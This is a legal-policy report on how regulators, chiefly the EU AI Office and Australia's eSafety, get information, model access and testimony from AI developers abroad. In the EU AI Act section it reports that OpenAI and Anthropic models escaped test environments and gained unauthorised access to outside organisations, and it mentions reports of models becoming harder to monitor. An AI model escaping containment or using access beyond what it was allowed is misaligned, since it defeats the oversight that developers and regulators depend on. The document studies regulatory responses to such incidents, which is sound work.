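# Can AI regulators obtain information and testimony from developers abroad?

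## What it means to reach someone abroad

AI regulators are public authorities that check whether companies building or selling artificial intelligence obey the law. A few are new, such as the EU AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most are older authorities for data protection, competition, online safety or financial markets whose powers now also cover AI. All of them depend on information that others hold. When the holder is in another country, the regulator faces a legal problem that long predates AI, and the law on it comes mainly from disputes over cartels, bribery and, in one famous case, a collision at sea.

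### Who holds the evidence

Information about a large AI model is rarely all in one place. The parent company keeps the training records, internal test results and minutes of the meetings at which managers decided to release the model. A research office in a second country may have written part of the code. A cloud company, perhaps in a third country, runs the computers and keeps logs of who used them and when. Data-labelling contractors, whose workers rate answers or mark up training examples, have the instructions those workers followed. Outside evaluators have test reports, often under a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Much of the information exists only in people's memories, and the engineer who knows why the team dropped a particular safety test may since have changed both employer and country. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the EU AI Act applies to systems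 that act on their own, singles out incidents involving several firms' systems, because different actors then hold the relevant information.

A regulator may want four things from these people: documents, access to the model, personal data, and testimony. Each is generally harder to obtain from abroad than the one before it.

Documents are the easiest to obtain from abroad because copies can be sent without anyone travelling. A company with an office in the regulator's country can usually get the file from headquarters by email, so disputes tend to be about whether that office is required to get it.

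Access to the model is harder, because a regulator needs the model running to test it. The developer can hand over the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model and often the most valuable thing the firm owns. Or it can open a connection to its own machines, but then the developer chooses which version the regulator tests. The developer's home government may also intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, took export-control action against the American developer Anthropic. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes this as the most aggressive federal intervention yet against a leading generative AI firm. A government that can restrict foreign access to a model could presumably restrict a foreign regulator's access too, even if the developer were willing to grant it.

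Requests for personal data, such as users' conversations, labellers' files or staff messages, affect the rights of people who are not party to the dispute. The developer cannot waive those rights, and the law of the country where it collected the data may forbid sending it abroad. Companies raise data protection objections even to requests for ordinary business documents. When the British competition regulator asked BMW's German parent for documents in 2022, the company replied that even voluntary compliance risked breaching German and EU data protection law, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024).

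Testimony is usually the hardest evidence to obtain from abroad, because a witness cannot be copied and sent like a document. The witness must either agree to speak or be within reach of a court that can punish refusal, and a local subsidiary cannot produce an engineer who has left the group. An official who travels abroad to question a witness is also doing government business on another state's territory. Some statutes let regulators require limited testimony about documents. For example, section 26 of the UK's Competition Act 1998 lets the regulator require a company's present or past employees to explain a document the company has produced.

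This ordering is only a rule of thumb. A willing engineer can travel to testify, and a spreadsheet of user conversations is both a document and personal data.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Under international law, a state's power to make rules (*jurisdiction to prescribe*) can extend to conduct abroad that has effects at home. But a state may not use its power to carry out those rules by official acts (*jurisdiction to enforce*) on another state's territory without that state's consent.

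Suppose a firm in country A, with no office in country B, sells a chatbot to people in B, and the chatbot breaks B's rules on child safety. B may fine the firm for those sales and collect the fine from any money the firm keeps in B. But B may not send an inspector to the firm's office in A to go through its files unless A agrees.

The classic authority is a 1927 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him. The international court sided with Turkey, which had made the arrest in its own port. It held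 that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule that permits it, but has wide discretion to apply its own laws at home to things that happened elsewhere.

Lawyers have since put some limits on that discretion. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, examines the 2018 edition of an influential American summary of the law, which requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate, normally territory, nationality or security. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define how weak a territorial link can be, and asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough. It is similarly unclear whether letting people download a model from a foreign server is enough, but there is no such doubt when the developer sells to local customers.

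Legislators can therefore write very broad laws. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Parliament can enact such a clause, but whether a British inspector could enter an office in San Francisco would still depend on the United States. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that even inside the EU, coercive measures on a member state's territory need coordination with national authorities.

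*Extraterritorial compulsion* is an order, backed by a penalty, that requires a person or company to produce something located abroad. It falls between a fine and an inspection. It is the most common case in practice and the difficult one, and courts disagree about it.

In 1977 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then investigating the fibreglass insulation industry, issued four copies of a subpoena for documents to the French company Saint-Gobain. One went by registered mail to its headquarters in Paris. The others went to the company's delegate in New York, the home of the delegate's daughter and a lawyer in Washington. The courts rejected the three American deliveries, and in *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson* (1980) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to enforce the subpoena mailed to Paris too. The judges reasoned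 that a letter telling someone about a lawsuit is fairly harmless, but a subpoena carries a threat, so delivering one in Paris was an act of American sovereign power on French soil. They also objected that the FTC was using compulsion before anyone had shown that Saint-Gobain's conduct had harmed American commerce, which was the only ground on which American law could apply to it. Yet they accepted that the FTC could have obtained a valid enforcement order for the same documents in Paris if it had handed the subpoena to a Saint-Gobain director inside the United States.

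The FTC had relied on the older case of Harry Blackmer, who fled to France in the 1920s when the Teapot Dome scandal broke. Congress passed a statute to summon such witnesses home for criminal trials, Blackmer ignored the summons, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding of contempt. The appeals court thought the case did not help the FTC, because Blackmer was an American citizen and owed his government testimony wherever he lived. An American engineer working in Paris could therefore be held in contempt for ignoring such a summons, but a French colleague could not.

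The Court of Appeal read the regulator's powers more broadly in the BMW and Volkswagen case. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected a cartel over the recycling of old cars. It demanded documents from the German parent companies as well as their British subsidiaries, and when BMW's parent refused, the CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. A tribunal quashed the fine, calling the CMA's reading of its statute "aggressively extraterritorial". The Court of Appeal disagreed. Parliament had banned cartels formed abroad if the members meant to carry them out in Britain, and in the judges' view it must have meant the regulator to be able to investigate them, because otherwise conspirators could avoid investigation by moving offshore. But the ruling gave the CMA no new means of enforcing its demands abroad, and its own barrister conceded that a raid on premises there was "out of the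 question" and that penalties against a foreign firm could be difficult to enforce.

Both courts asked what a national legislature had intended, so a new statute can change the answer. Congress had already amended the FTC's powers over people abroad when the Saint-Gobain ruling came out.

### Finding a hold at home

Since a threat works only where the regulator can carry it out, regulators look for something belonging to the company in their own territory.

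Regulators usually reach a company abroad through a local subsidiary. The European Commission told an OECD forum in 2018 that it had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines against companies outside the European Economic Area. Instead, it frequently sent its request to an EU subsidiary and asked it to answer for the whole group. How much the subsidiary must produce depends on the legal test. Under the *control test*, a company must produce what it can obtain, wherever the material is held. This works well for getting a subsidiary's documents from its parent, because the parent can give it orders, and it also covers a cloud host that can call up data from its own servers abroad. The test is a poor way to get a parent's documents from its subsidiary. BMW's British subsidiary told the CMA that it could not call for documents held by its parent, and the tribunal accepted that a subsidiary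 answers only for what it controls.

Competition law can avoid this problem because it can treat a whole corporate group as one "undertaking". The law firm Ashurst took the Court of Appeal's ruling to mean that a British company can no longer use contractual or other limits on its access to group documents abroad as a defence. A regulator whose statute refers only to ordinary companies may be limited to the narrower test.

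A court at home can also put pressure on a foreign firm by freezing its bank account or seizing its property. A representative gives the regulator less leverage. The EU AI Act requires a developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there to appoint an *authorised representative*, a person or firm inside the EU who deals with the regulator. The AI Office then has somebody to contact, but perhaps few assets to seize.

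A regulator that can ban a product can tell the developer to answer or lose access to the market. For a firm with many local customers, this may matter far more than £15,000 a day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries' AI governance, includes market-access arrangements and decisions about foreign AI providers among its criteria for cross-border enforcement. However, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models once they are in use, observes that domestic regulation reaches a foreign provider only if the provider sells into the territory or operates there. A developer with no customers, staff or money in the country can ignore the regulator's request.

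### Laws that block and courts that weigh

Even a company with a great deal to lose may have a legal reason to refuse. A *blocking statute* forbids people or companies to give information to foreign authorities except through approved channels, and France has the best-known example. A company subject to both such a law and a foreign order risks a penalty whichever it obeys. In a note to the State Department about the FTC's subpoena, the French embassy warned that answering some of the requests could expose the company's directors to civil and criminal liability in France. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the note in *FTC v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-A-Mousson* (1980). Britain has also resisted foreign legal orders, passing the Protection of Trading Interests Act in the 1980s to stop the enforcement in Britain of the triple damages that American courts award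 in antitrust cases.

*Comity* is a court's weighing of a foreign state's interests before it orders something that state forbids. In *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court quoted a textbook's description of it as "neighbourliness, mutual respect, and the friendly waiver of technicalities". It is less than binding law, and lawyers use the word for several things. Dodge (2016), on American law, cites Supreme Court cases that invoke comity to enforce foreign judgments, to narrow American antitrust law and to let foreign states sue. The weighing is not always neutral. Ryngaert observes that under the current American approach, an intrusion on another state's authority can count as reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest, even where the foreign interests are greater.

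### Criminal, civil and administrative proceedings

The alternative to ordering is asking the other state for help, and how a regulator may ask depends on the type of proceeding.

In criminal cases, prosecutors can use *mutual legal assistance*, the treaty procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* explains that, for practical and diplomatic reasons, a criminal investigation in another country needs the host authorities' acquiescence or consent, and preferably their assistance. To protect the state that helps, the treaties limit how prosecutors may use the documents and set rules for returning them, and that state can still refuse a request.

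In a civil case one party sues another, usually for money. After a French-built aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, Dennis Jones and two others sued its makers, two French state-owned companies, in an American court, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court. Civil cases are also covered by a treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which lets courts request evidence from each other in civil or commercial matters. The Supreme Court decided in 1987 that American litigants need not use the convention first.

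An administrative proceeding is an inquiry that a regulator runs under its own powers, when nobody has been charged with a crime or sued. Although Saint-Gobain was a principal target of the FTC's investigation, the D.C. Circuit classed it as "merely a third-party witness". Most AI regulators work mainly through such proceedings, which most treaties on evidence don't cover. They have to rely on *administrative assistance*, meaning help from other regulators, which is often limited. In 2020 the CMA signed a memorandum with the competition authorities of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on sharing information and experience. An annex contained a model agreement for helping with each other's investigations, but none of the authorities ever concluded such an agreement.

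A regulator can have more power to demand information from abroad when no system of mutual legal assistance covers its cases. In the KBR case, Britain's Serious Fraud Office had ordered an American company to produce documents held outside the United Kingdom, and the UK Supreme Court refused to allow it. The judges said Parliament had built an elaborate system of mutual legal assistance for criminal cases and was most unlikely to have let prosecutors bypass it. Three years later, the Court of Appeal found no such system for competition cases and took this as a sign that Parliament meant the Competition and Markets Authority to send its demands abroad directly.

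### Four questions

Any attempt to get evidence from abroad raises four questions: whom the authority asked, under what power, what stood in the way, and what it obtained. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nahas*, an American case from the 1980s, the Commission, which regulates American futures markets, issued an investigative subpoena to Nahas, a Brazilian citizen in São Paulo. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, a Brazilian lawyer chosen from a State Department list left copies with people at Nahas's office and home.

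Nahas ignored the subpoena and then a court order, so the court froze his American assets. The freeze drew his first formal response, in November 1983. According to the judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nahas*, the response came with an affidavit from a São Paulo law professor that serving the subpoena had violated Brazilian and international law, and Brazil sent letters of protest. In 1984 the appeals court set the orders aside under American law, because Congress had not clearly authorised the Commission to subpoena a foreign citizen in a foreign country.

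## The EU AI Office's first requests to developers worldwide

The EU's legislators avoided the problem that defeated the Nahas subpoena by stating in the AI Act that it applies to developers abroad. A developer with no office, staff or property in the EU still has to answer the AI Office if it sells its model there, and it risks a large fine if it refuses. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026.

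### How the Act applies to a developer with no EU office

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. So the Act covers a company in Hangzhou that lets people in Lyon use its model over the internet, but not one that keeps its model out of the EU. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the provider puts it on the market, and lawyers have relied on that exemption to question the extent of the Commission's powers.

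Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it markets a model in the EU. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation the Act requires, and keep a copy for the AI Office for ten years. It must also give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, whatever the Office needs to judge compliance. The mandate must allow the AI Office to deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. The Commission can therefore deliver its letter inside the EU and avoid the objection that defeated the FTC's subpoena to Saint-Gobain.

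The representative has little power over the developer. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why, which leaves the AI Office without its contact. The Act also does not make the representative liable for the developer's fines, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows authorities to hold a foreign platform's representative liable.

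Developers do not need a representative in the EU for models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A small foreign laboratory that publishes its weights may therefore have no contact in the EU, in which case the Commission would have to send any questions abroad. The laboratory must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

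### From a question to a fine

Article 91 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* reproduces in full, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

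Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when the provider's answers are insufficient or when the Office is investigating systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this part of the procedure to competition law.

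Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to refusals, false answers and breaches of the substantive rules, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by staying silent about a breach. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed nine billion euros for a company the size of Alphabet. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1% or 7.5 million euros, for ignoring a request or refusing access, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

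National courts and bailiffs in the member states can enforce a Commission fine against a developer's European bank accounts and the money its European customers owe it. Outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court's help, so the threat of losing the EU market probably matters more than the fine to a developer without such assets.

### The dispute over Mythos

In spring 2026, before it had any of these powers, the Commission tried to get access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws worried governments, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited number of organisations. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also declined to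 meet members of the Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, offered the Commission access to its own new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its discussions with governments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Parliament the same in a written answer, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, which advises on cybersecurity but does not enforce the AI Act.

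The Commission might have had trouble even if its powers had been in force. Sioli said she hoped Anthropic would follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the Act's obligations, if it released Mythos to the general public. The research exemption may cover a model until its provider markets it in the EU. Release to a few selected customers is a borderline case, because supplying even a handful of European firms on commercial terms would arguably place the model on the market.

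Officials also disagreed about how much the access mattered. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, thought frontier models were not "doomsday" for security and said companies were already patching their own flaws with weaker models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted the debate to cover all such models and the basic defences that member states had neglected. Virkkunen was more worried in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said AI could produce in minutes or hours attack tools that had taken human experts far longer, and that a major vulnerability could sell for over a million euros on the grey market.

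### What evaluators may now demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), finalised in July, requires that any decision demanding access specify the technical means and set a deadline. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The access can extend to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and they may have all the access that the provider gives its own employees, or more. The provider may not restrict the connection in ways that impede a proper test, and the Commission can specify how fast the connection must be.

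The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions would know which weaknesses the AI Office was looking for and could train the model to pass. Employee-level access should also make it harder for a developer to show officials a version of the model that behaves better than the one in use.

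The evaluators can do all of this over a network from Brussels. The regulation gives them a right to log in but does not mention entering a building. The company still has to open the connection, and the Commission can fine it if it refuses. In urgent cases, where the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach, it may order the provider to keep the model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation has no rule for a provider whose own government forbids it to share the weights, a real possibility after the US government's export-control action against Anthropic in June 2026.

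It is also uncertain how many evaluations the AI Office could carry out. Virkkunen told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

### The letters of August 2026

For a year, the AI Office had held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Three weeks after those powers took effect, the Office sent its first letters rather than beginning with evaluations.

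The Commission did not name the recipients, but the reports agree that more than 30 companies received letters. Accounts of the questions differ. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the questions concerned safety, security and how the companies trained their models. A few days later, Regnier said the letters were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. Read alone, either statement suggests that all the companies got the same questions.

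Virkkunen gave a more precise account in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said only some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with others. Separate questions about copyright had gone to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

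Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers before the AI Office, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties. This is consistent with what the spokesmen said if they were describing the letters as a whole, most of which asked about copyright, and a smaller group of developers also had to answer questions on safety. It is unclear whether every developer that got safety questions also got copyright questions.

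The safety questions followed Article 55 closely. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories protected their models, physically and against hackers, from theft by humans or AI. The Commission also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. In October she told the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

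The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer it falsely. The Commission can fine a company for not answering only after repeating the request as a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) describes the requests as binding. Euractiv, however, reports a similar two-step process, with a fine for not answering only after a second request. If the AI Office follows the competition model, the August recipients could have ignored the first letter without immediate penalty.

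### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Two incidents had made the safety questions urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

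Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is uncertain whether the two companies were among the August recipients. Virkkunen first named them in October, when she also said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the breaches to October.

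By late November the Commission was asking more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies may have some right to withhold answers to such questions. In its 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Court of Justice let the Commission demand documents and factual answers in cartel cases, but not an admission of the infringement itself. Model developers could probably rely on the same principle.

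Both companies replied. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month or be delayed until January. The Commission had therefore obtained written answers from two American companies within a few months, and by its own account had not yet used its power to demand access to their models. Its published statements on replies cover only these two companies, and it is not known what the Chinese firms answered.

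It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. They happened during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their argument, because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. The models did end up in real systems, but through an accidental escape, which hardly resembles a planned trial.

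The Commission can base an argument on Article 55, which obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to maintain if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU. A request for information is also easier to defend than a fine, because Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary for assessing compliance, and an escape during testing is evidence about the security procedures a company applies to the models it sells.

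In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also see a weakness in written answers, because the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier had already said publicly in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The Digital Services Act is a guide to the likely pace of enforcement. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's obligations taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

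### Engineers and offices

The AI Office can ask OpenAI in writing how a model got out of its test environment, but it cannot require the engineer who built that environment to testify. Neither the Act's rules on model providers nor the implementing regulation includes a power to summon witnesses. Under Article 91, only the provider or its representative has to answer, not a former employee, a cloud host or an outside evaluator. The closest thing to an interview is the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may start before requesting information or access, and the company decides whom to send.

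These rules also don't let officials enter a developer's offices, although the Commission can do so under other laws it enforces, as the table shows. Territorial limits don't explain the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, where EU inspectors could go without infringing a non-EU country's sovereignty.

| | AI Act, rules for model providers | Digital Services Act | EU competition law |
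|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer written questions | The provider or its representative | The platform, and other businesses likely to have the information | Companies and their associations |
| Interviews | No express power | With the person's consent | With the person's consent |
| Inspection of offices | No | Yes | Yes, and of private homes with a court's permission |
| Maximum fine for refusing information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
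| Daily penalty for continued refusal | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Interviews under the two older laws require consent. The Commission can record what an engineer agrees to tell it and use the record as evidence, but it cannot punish an engineer who refuses. Engineers could talk to the AI Office voluntarily anyway, and the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

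The larger difference is in inspections. Inspectors may ask any member of staff to explain a document or a fact, and under the Digital Services Act they may require explanations of the company's algorithms and data handling. A company that obstructs them risks a fine. An inspection in Dublin might therefore produce spoken answers from the engineers who work there. It would be less effective at obtaining information held elsewhere, although the Commission has used an inspection of the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech's European offices to demand data stored in China.

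National competition authorities have broader interview powers than the Commission. A 2019 directive requires every member state to let its authority summon company representatives, and any other person who may have relevant information, to an interview. A French or German official investigating a cartel between AI developers could summon an engineer who lived in the country, but the AI Office could not summon the same engineer about a safety failure at their firm.

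The Act does give the AI Office one indirect way to enter a developer's premises. Where the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, as with ChatGPT, Article 75 as adopted in 2024 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that checks whether goods on sale are safe and lawful. Those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises, but they serve to enforce the rules on AI systems, not those on the underlying models. The Commission might be able to enter a developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine, but not to find out why the model behind it escaped from a test.

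## Australia's notices to four American chatbot companies, and Britain's to 4chan

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, publishes summaries of the answers it gets, while the EU's AI Office has published almost nothing about the answers it got from model developers. In March 2026 eSafety published a summary on four American companies whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. That same month Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan, which had ignored two sets of written questions. 4chan does not make AI, but the law Ofcom used against it also covers some chatbots, and a small AI company could refuse to answer in the same way.

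### Questions to four chatbot companies

On 16 October 2025 the Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, sent notices under section 56(2) of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 to Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (which runs Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the section lets the regulator require a one-off report on how a service meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's minimum standards for online services. A company can be fined for failing to report, but not for falling short of the standards. When it announced the notices, eSafety warned of court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

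eSafety's questions covered July to September 2025. It asked how many people worked on safety, how the company checked users' ages, and what it did when someone tried to generate child abuse material or wrote about self-harm. It also asked for the name and version of every model behind the service, the type of developer each came from, how the company tested it, and the error rate of every filter.

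All four companies answered. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, eleven of them contracted moderators. Chai reported 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to safety, though Nomi said its seven staff spent time on it.

All four said they did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Character.AI and Chai said they tested every model in use, while Nomi and Chub AI tested only some. Chub AI changed nothing as a result during the three months. It also did not check its models' output, and relied on choosing models it thought less likely to generate adult content. Nomi did not check its main model's output for pornography.

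None of the companies had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on the age that users gave when signing up, and Chai took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 8% had used an AI companion, which is equivalent to about 200,000 children nationwide.

The companies could provide less information about models they had not built. Chub AI ran only models adapted by members of open-source communities, and two-thirds of Nomi's models were standard commercial ones. eSafety accepts that a company using other people's models may not know what data went into them. Chai said an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked the messages users sent to it, but not the model's replies. To get the training records of a model supplied by another company, eSafety would have to question the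 developer, which might be in a third country.

eSafety did not verify any of the answers, and one is hard to square with its findings. Chai described a separate model that gave users "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", yet eSafety lists Chai among three companies that did not direct users to help when they wrote about self-harm. Perhaps eSafety had referrals to a helpline in mind. A few test conversations might have settled the point.

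### What changed in Australia

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s there. Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia, and Nomi promised more age checks. eSafety presents these changes as improvements that followed its notices, but there were other causes. Character.AI had announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors everywhere, after American families sued it. Most of Australia's new Age-Restricted Material Codes, which require companion chatbots to keep sexual material from children, took effect on 9 March 2026. Ignoring a direction to comply with the codes can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

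Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking Australian internet addresses. According to eSafety's press release, it withdrew after the October notices, but eSafety's detailed findings date the block to 1 October, fifteen days before them. Both accounts could be right if eSafety had approached the company informally first. Chub AI still had to answer its notice, which covered months when Australians could use the service.

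Before the block, Australians who searched for certain characters on Chub AI saw a message advising them to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. Australians who use one can presumably still reach the service, but eSafety now has much less leverage over the company.

### X Corp's incomplete answer

Another eSafety case showed the four companies the possible consequences of an incomplete answer. On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a notice with 31 questions about child abuse material, due on 29 March. On 15 March Twitter merged into X Corp, which replied on time but skipped some questions and answered others only in part. eSafety pointed out the gaps, and X Corp sent the missing answers on 5 May, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026).

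eSafety therefore had its answers in just over ten weeks, but the argument about the penalty took three more years. eSafety fined the company A$610,500 in October 2023. X Corp went to court, where its barrister argued that sanctions could not pass to another company through a merger, as AAP's *X Corp's failed court bid avoids 'concerning precedent'* reports. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument in October 2024. On 31 July 2025 an appeal court upheld the ruling, according to Sinha (2025), in *X loses appeal against Australia's online-safety regulator*. The decision is useful to AI regulators because AI companies often merge or reorganise, and a company could otherwise escape a pending question by changing its legal form.

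In May 2026 X Corp admitted the breach and agreed to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's legal costs. Justice Wheelahan approved the penalty, which was close to the maximum of A$687,500. That maximum applied to the whole breach, which lasted more than five weeks, so the daily rate eSafety quotes may overstate what a company risks in practice.

The Australian statute gives companies one defence, because section 57 requires them to answer only to the extent that they are "capable of doing so". Justice Wheelahan noted that the phrase could have led to extensive argument if X Corp had not admitted the breach. A chatbot company with poor records can also use this defence. Chub AI told eSafety that it had no error rates for any of its filters, and Nomi said it no longer recorded error rates for some of its own.

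### 4chan's refusal

In its first notice to 4chan, on 14 April 2025, Ofcom asked only for the site's written assessment of the risk that its users would encounter illegal content, which Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires such sites to make. 4chan did not reply. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June, and on 16 June it sent a *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information* (2025), asking for 4chan's worldwide revenue so that it could set a fine. Ofcom emailed this notice, with copies to 4chan's advertising and press addresses, and 4chan ignored it too.

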